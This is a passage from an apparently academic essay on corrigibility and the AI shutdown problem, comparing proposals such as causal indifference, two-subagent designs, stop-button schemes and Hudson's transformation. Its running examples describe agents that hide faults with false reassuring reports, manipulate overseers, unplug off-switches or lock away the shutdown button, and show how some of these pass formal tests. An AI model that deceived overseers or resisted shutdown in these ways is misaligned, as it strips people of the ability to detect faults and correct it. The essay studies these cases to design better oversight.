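The agent's influence on its overseers matters for vigilance, which depends on the information they actually have. Suppose that letting a sound pipeline agent carry on is worth 2, letting a faulty one carry on costs 10, and stopping is worth 0. Suppose also that the overseers always stop an agent when they have evidence of a fault. If the falsely reassuring agent sends its usual report and the monitor flags nothing, there is a fault in one week out of nine. The expected value of letting it carry on is

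8/9 × 2 − 1/9 × 10 ≈ 0.67

Letting the agent run is better than stopping it, so overseers who do so are vigilant. If the agent also obeys shutdown requests, it is shutdown instructable, even though it hid a fault that would have led them to stop it.

If the loss from a fault is 20 instead of 10, the expected value falls to about −0.44. Vigilant overseers would then stop the agent in every unflagged week. These overseers seldom do, so the agent fails the vigilance condition. With the other numbers unchanged, the lie violates that condition only if the loss from a fault is more than 16. Carey and Everitt say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The example suggests a weaker conclusion, that the agent can't use them to avoid shutdown when its overseers would be better off stopping it.

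The condition also counts against honest agents whose overseers are careless. If the overseers act on evidence of a fault only 90% of the time, as in the original example, they leave a known fault running in 2% of weeks with the honest agent. With the falsely reassuring agent, the figure is only 1%, because they know of about half as many faults. Yet if each fault loses them 10, the honest agent is worth 1.32 a week to them and the falsely reassuring agent 0.47.

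Carey and Everitt require vigilance with probability 1 because of their theorem that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction. The theorem covers changes in what people want, and in how they behave as a result, as long as they stay as vigilant as before. To prove that no weaker condition is enough, they take any case of disobedience or lapse in vigilance and construct human values that make it arbitrarily harmful.

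An agent can therefore stop at all the right times and still be obstructive. In one version of the example, the chatbot manipulates the person, works out from their request what they really want, and then does the opposite of what they asked. If the person just wants the chatbot to obey, this outcome is worth −1, whereas shutting down would have been worth 0.

They acknowledge two limits. Vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, which would make instructions much less useful. The definition also allows some manipulation. An agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power might satisfy the definition because the benefits outweigh the harm.

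### Setting the request by hand

An agent's designers can also use interventions to remove its motive for influencing the request. Carey and Everitt analyse a method called causal indifference, which they credit to Taylor (2016). The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[N | do(H = 1)] + E[D | do(H = 0)]

where N scores its ordinary task and D penalises it for failing to shut down. The request has a fixed value in each term, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the overseers' minds. This is a path-specific objective, with the request as the delicate part.

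The second term improves on the remedy that Soares and colleagues tried. Their remedy gives an agent no reason to prepare for shutdown, so it may build sub-agents that nobody can stop. A causally indifferent agent loses points in the second term if it can't stop when told to.

Suppose a fault goes unflagged one week, and another week's work is worth 10 to the agent. An ordinary agent expects 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if it falsely reports that all is well, and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if it admits the fault. A causally indifferent agent scores 10 either way, so it has no reason to lie or to tell the truth. If describing the fault takes time that reduces its output by 0.1, it prefers to send the standard report that all is well.

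Carey and Everitt point out that a causally indifferent agent has no motive to inform its overseers. To prove that causal indifference makes an agent shutdown instructable, they have to assume that the overseers will be vigilant. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a similar design in physical terms. The AI ignores a hand moving towards its button and switches off once it sees the button pressed. If somebody leaves the button on the floor, the AI won't try to avoid standing on it.

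Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent into two subagents. One pursues the ordinary task and plans as if do(button unpressed) holds, while the other pursues shutdown and plans as if do(button pressed) holds. The agent takes a default action unless both agree on another. Because each subagent is certain of the button's state, each should be willing to bet all its influence on it, and the winner then controls the agent's actions. Until then, the shutdown subagent can veto plans that would make stopping impossible.

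The proposal leaves open how the two subagents should bargain. A.H. (2024) tries Nash bargaining, a standard method, in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*. Wentworth replies that this attempt mainly lacks the interventions, which remove the incentive to manipulate the button.

In the pipeline, the task subagent gains nothing by hiding the fault because it expects no shutdown, and the shutdown subagent gains nothing by revealing it because it expects the button to be pressed whatever happens. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related gap, which is that their agent does not try to keep the button working and doesn't particularly care if its actions happen to kill the people who would press it.

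### Setting the wish instead of the request

An agent might take better care of the button if the intervention came one step earlier. *Stop button*, a 2021 forum post, sets whether people *want* to press the button and leaves the agent to deal with what follows. In the branch where they want to press it, the agent scores well if the button is pressed and the agent shuts down. In the branch where they don't, it scores well by doing its ordinary task. The agent in effect treats the two branches as equally likely and assumes that it can't influence which one it is in.

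Such an agent has a reason to keep the button working and within reach, because anyone who wants to press it should succeed. In one of the post's cases, people trust the AI so much that they destroy the button, and the AI scores badly in the branch where they want to stop it. It scores better if it explains why they should keep the button.

The post also describes several flaws in its own proposal. The AI might build an elaborate system to monitor people for signs that they want to press the button. It has no incentive to make its other plans stop when it is shut down, so machines it had already started could keep running. It is also unclear whose wish should count, since requiring that no human wants to stop the AI would mean everyone has to agree to let it run.

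### A wish with causes

A commenter on the post objected with an example. On Monday, the AI's prospects are so poor that it would do better by being shut down than by continuing its task. It considers frightening people into pressing the shutdown button but decides against it, because a wish for shutdown that it caused doesn't count. On Tuesday, it starts building something lethal, and people who see this want to stop it. By Monday's reasoning, their wish doesn't count either, since it came from watching the AI, so the AI locks the doors to the button. The commenter couldn't see how one rule could make the AI ignore the wish on Monday and respect it on Tuesday.

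The reply in *Stop button* relies on how the AI would be trained. At some point in simulated episodes, the trainers make people want the AI to stop, including in episodes where it has already done something alarming. A policy of locking the doors would lose points in all these episodes, whether or not people also had their own reasons for wanting the AI to stop. The AI could not tell a wish that the trainers imposed from one that it had provoked.

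The commenter still objected that people's wishes never respond to what the AI does in training, but do in the real world. A capable AI would notice the difference and might conclude that the kind of wish its goal depends on doesn't exist outside training. No one can predict how it would then behave. The commenter also noted that the AI would lose money by assuming that its actions don't affect people's wishes. Suppose it puts the chance that its overseers will want to stop it at one half, whatever it does. Just before it admits a fault, someone could bet it £1 at even odds that they will want to stop it. If they want to stop it after 90% of such admissions, the AI loses 80p per bet on average.

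This is another form of the presupposition problem. With full absence, the overseers have no agent to decide about. Here the agent exists, but the goal requires a wish to stop it that the agent had no part in causing. Overseers rarely have such a wish. They want to stop the pipeline agent because the monitor flagged something, or because of what the agent wrote or failed to write. An exception would be a budget cut that led them to stop every program in the building.

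This difficulty is less serious than the one with full absence, though. In a structural causal model, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. If the overseers already want to stop the agent, the outcome under do(wish = stop) is the actual outcome, so the agent's goal has a definite value, whereas under full absence the shutdown decision has no definite value. It remains uncertain whether an agent trained on imposed wishes would treat ordinary ones the same way, but experiments could help settle this.

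### Varying what the overseers want

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a later post on the same approach, suggests rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of for the outcome itself. Turner had already used a similar idea to identify manipulation. He imagines asking an AI for help choosing shoes. If he would end up with blue shoes whatever preferences he started with, the AI is probably manipulating him. Without manipulation, his choice would depend on what he wanted.

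We can apply this to the pipeline by keeping the agent and changing the overseers. Strict overseers want any faulty agent stopped, while lenient ones would tolerate a small fault to keep the data flowing. The table gives invented probabilities of shutdown in a week with an unflagged fault.

| Agent | Strict overseers | Lenient overseers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
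| Always reports "all is well" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Blocks every shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuts itself down | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Admits the fault but plays it down | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does the opposite of what they want | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The test identifies the falsely reassuring agent as well as the agents that block or force shutdown. Unlike the conventions for filling in a missing decision, it favours neither extreme. It doesn't require a world without the agent, because the overseers in every column have a real agent to decide about. An evaluator could run it by recruiting two groups of people with different priorities, or by giving simulated overseers different instructions.

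The test misses the interference of an agent that plays down its fault. The agent lowers the probability of shutdown by 0.4 for both groups, so the decision depends on their preferences as much as it did under honest reporting. The overseers still have some control, but the agent has biased the decision in its own favour.

The test can also wrongly flag an honest agent. In a week without a fault, strict and lenient overseers both want the agent to carry on, and each group shuts it down with probability 0.05, so the difference is 0. Similarly, if only the blue shoes fit, Turner might end up with them whatever he wanted. A difference of 0 is suspicious only when the preferences conflict given the facts, so the evaluator has to know the facts and choose preferences that conflict given them.

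Honest persuasion can shrink the difference between strict and lenient overseers' decisions just as deception can. Suppose the agent proves to strict overseers that a fault affects only a file nobody uses, and they let the agent run, as lenient overseers would have. To distinguish this from a trick, an evaluator has to check whether the proof was sound.

### Acting as if nobody could change the goal

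Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead compares an agent whose goal people can change with the same agent when its goal is guaranteed to persist. He treats shutdown as a special case of changing a goal, and defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same in both situations. An agent fails this test if it would unplug its off-switch only because somebody might use it, since it would leave the switch alone if its goal were certain to persist.

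To build such goals, Hudson first lets the agent reject updates without penalty. He then rewards each action with the value it would have had if the agent had rejected them, whether or not the agent did. This would leave the agent indifferent between accepting and rejecting updates, so he adds a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose the task is worth 10, unplugging the switch subtracts 1, the bonus is 0.1, and the human will stop the agent if it lets them.

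| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and reject stop requests | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task and accept stop requests | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch and reject stop requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and accept stop requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent rejects requests to stop. Under the new goal, it leaves the switch alone and accepts these requests, even though stopping means it never finishes the task.

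This works because unplugging the switch takes effort. Hudson notes that the new goal doesn't strictly discourage effortless ways of preventing updates, so designers need to ensure that disrupting the signals takes effort. That is hard to arrange for reports, because a false "all is well" takes no more effort than a true one. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the truth, and it will prefer to lie if lying saves effort. Hudson says his method covers only the first of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, shutting down on request, and that the goal itself would have to provide for the other two. His definition also protects only updates that come through "proper channels", which designers can define as broadly or narrowly as they like.

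Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down, and it could disable them first. One tile sent proper shutdown signals and the other sent improper ones. Agents with the new kind of goal usually disabled only the improper tile. The comparison agents almost never did this, even those rewarded for being updated. In the second, agents picked fruit and could receive a new goal if they picked unripe fruit under supervision. Agents with the new kind of goal stayed closest to the behaviour of agents that never received such signals, though a large reward for accepting updates also worked well. Neither experiment included a person whose decision the agent could influence by what it said.

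### Where a baseline remains

None of these methods involves a world without the agent, but most of them still compare the actual situation with an imagined one that somebody has to choose.

| Method | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Obedience | Nothing |
| Vigilance | What the overseers should know |
| Caution | The level of value that counts as 0 |
| Causal indifference and the stop-button proposal | How much weight each branch gets |
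| Two subagents | The default action |
| Varying the overseers' preferences | Which preferences to compare, and how large a difference to expect |
| Hudson's transformation | Which channels are proper |

A test of obedience has no hidden baseline because the right response to a shutdown request is always to stop, whoever made the request and for whatever reason. For the same reason, the test can't detect an agent that prevents anyone from making the request.

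The choice matters most for vigilance. If the overseers' knowledge includes only what the agent let them know, an agent can hide faults and still pass. An evaluator could instead judge the decision by what the overseers would have known from an honest report. That would catch the concealment, but it would bring back honest reporting as a baseline.

The weights in causal indifference and the stop-button proposal look like a baseline probability of shutdown, since equal weights give each branch a chance of one half. However, they only guide the agent's planning and don't estimate what the overseers would have decided. Badly chosen weights make the agent prepare too much or too little for shutdown, but they don't lead to a wrong judgment about whether it interfered. The default action in Wentworth and Lorell's design is closer to the baselines in impact measures, because each subagent compares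 every plan with it. If the default is to do nothing and the shutdown subagent is content with that, the subagent can veto all useful work.

Varying the overseers' preferences depends least on a baseline. If strict and lenient overseers disagree about how to handle a known fault, and the agent's report leads both to the same decision, that is a warning sign however much their decisions would have differed under honest reports. But if their decisions differ by 0.3, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent has weakened the overseers' control without knowing that honest reports would have produced a difference of 0.5.
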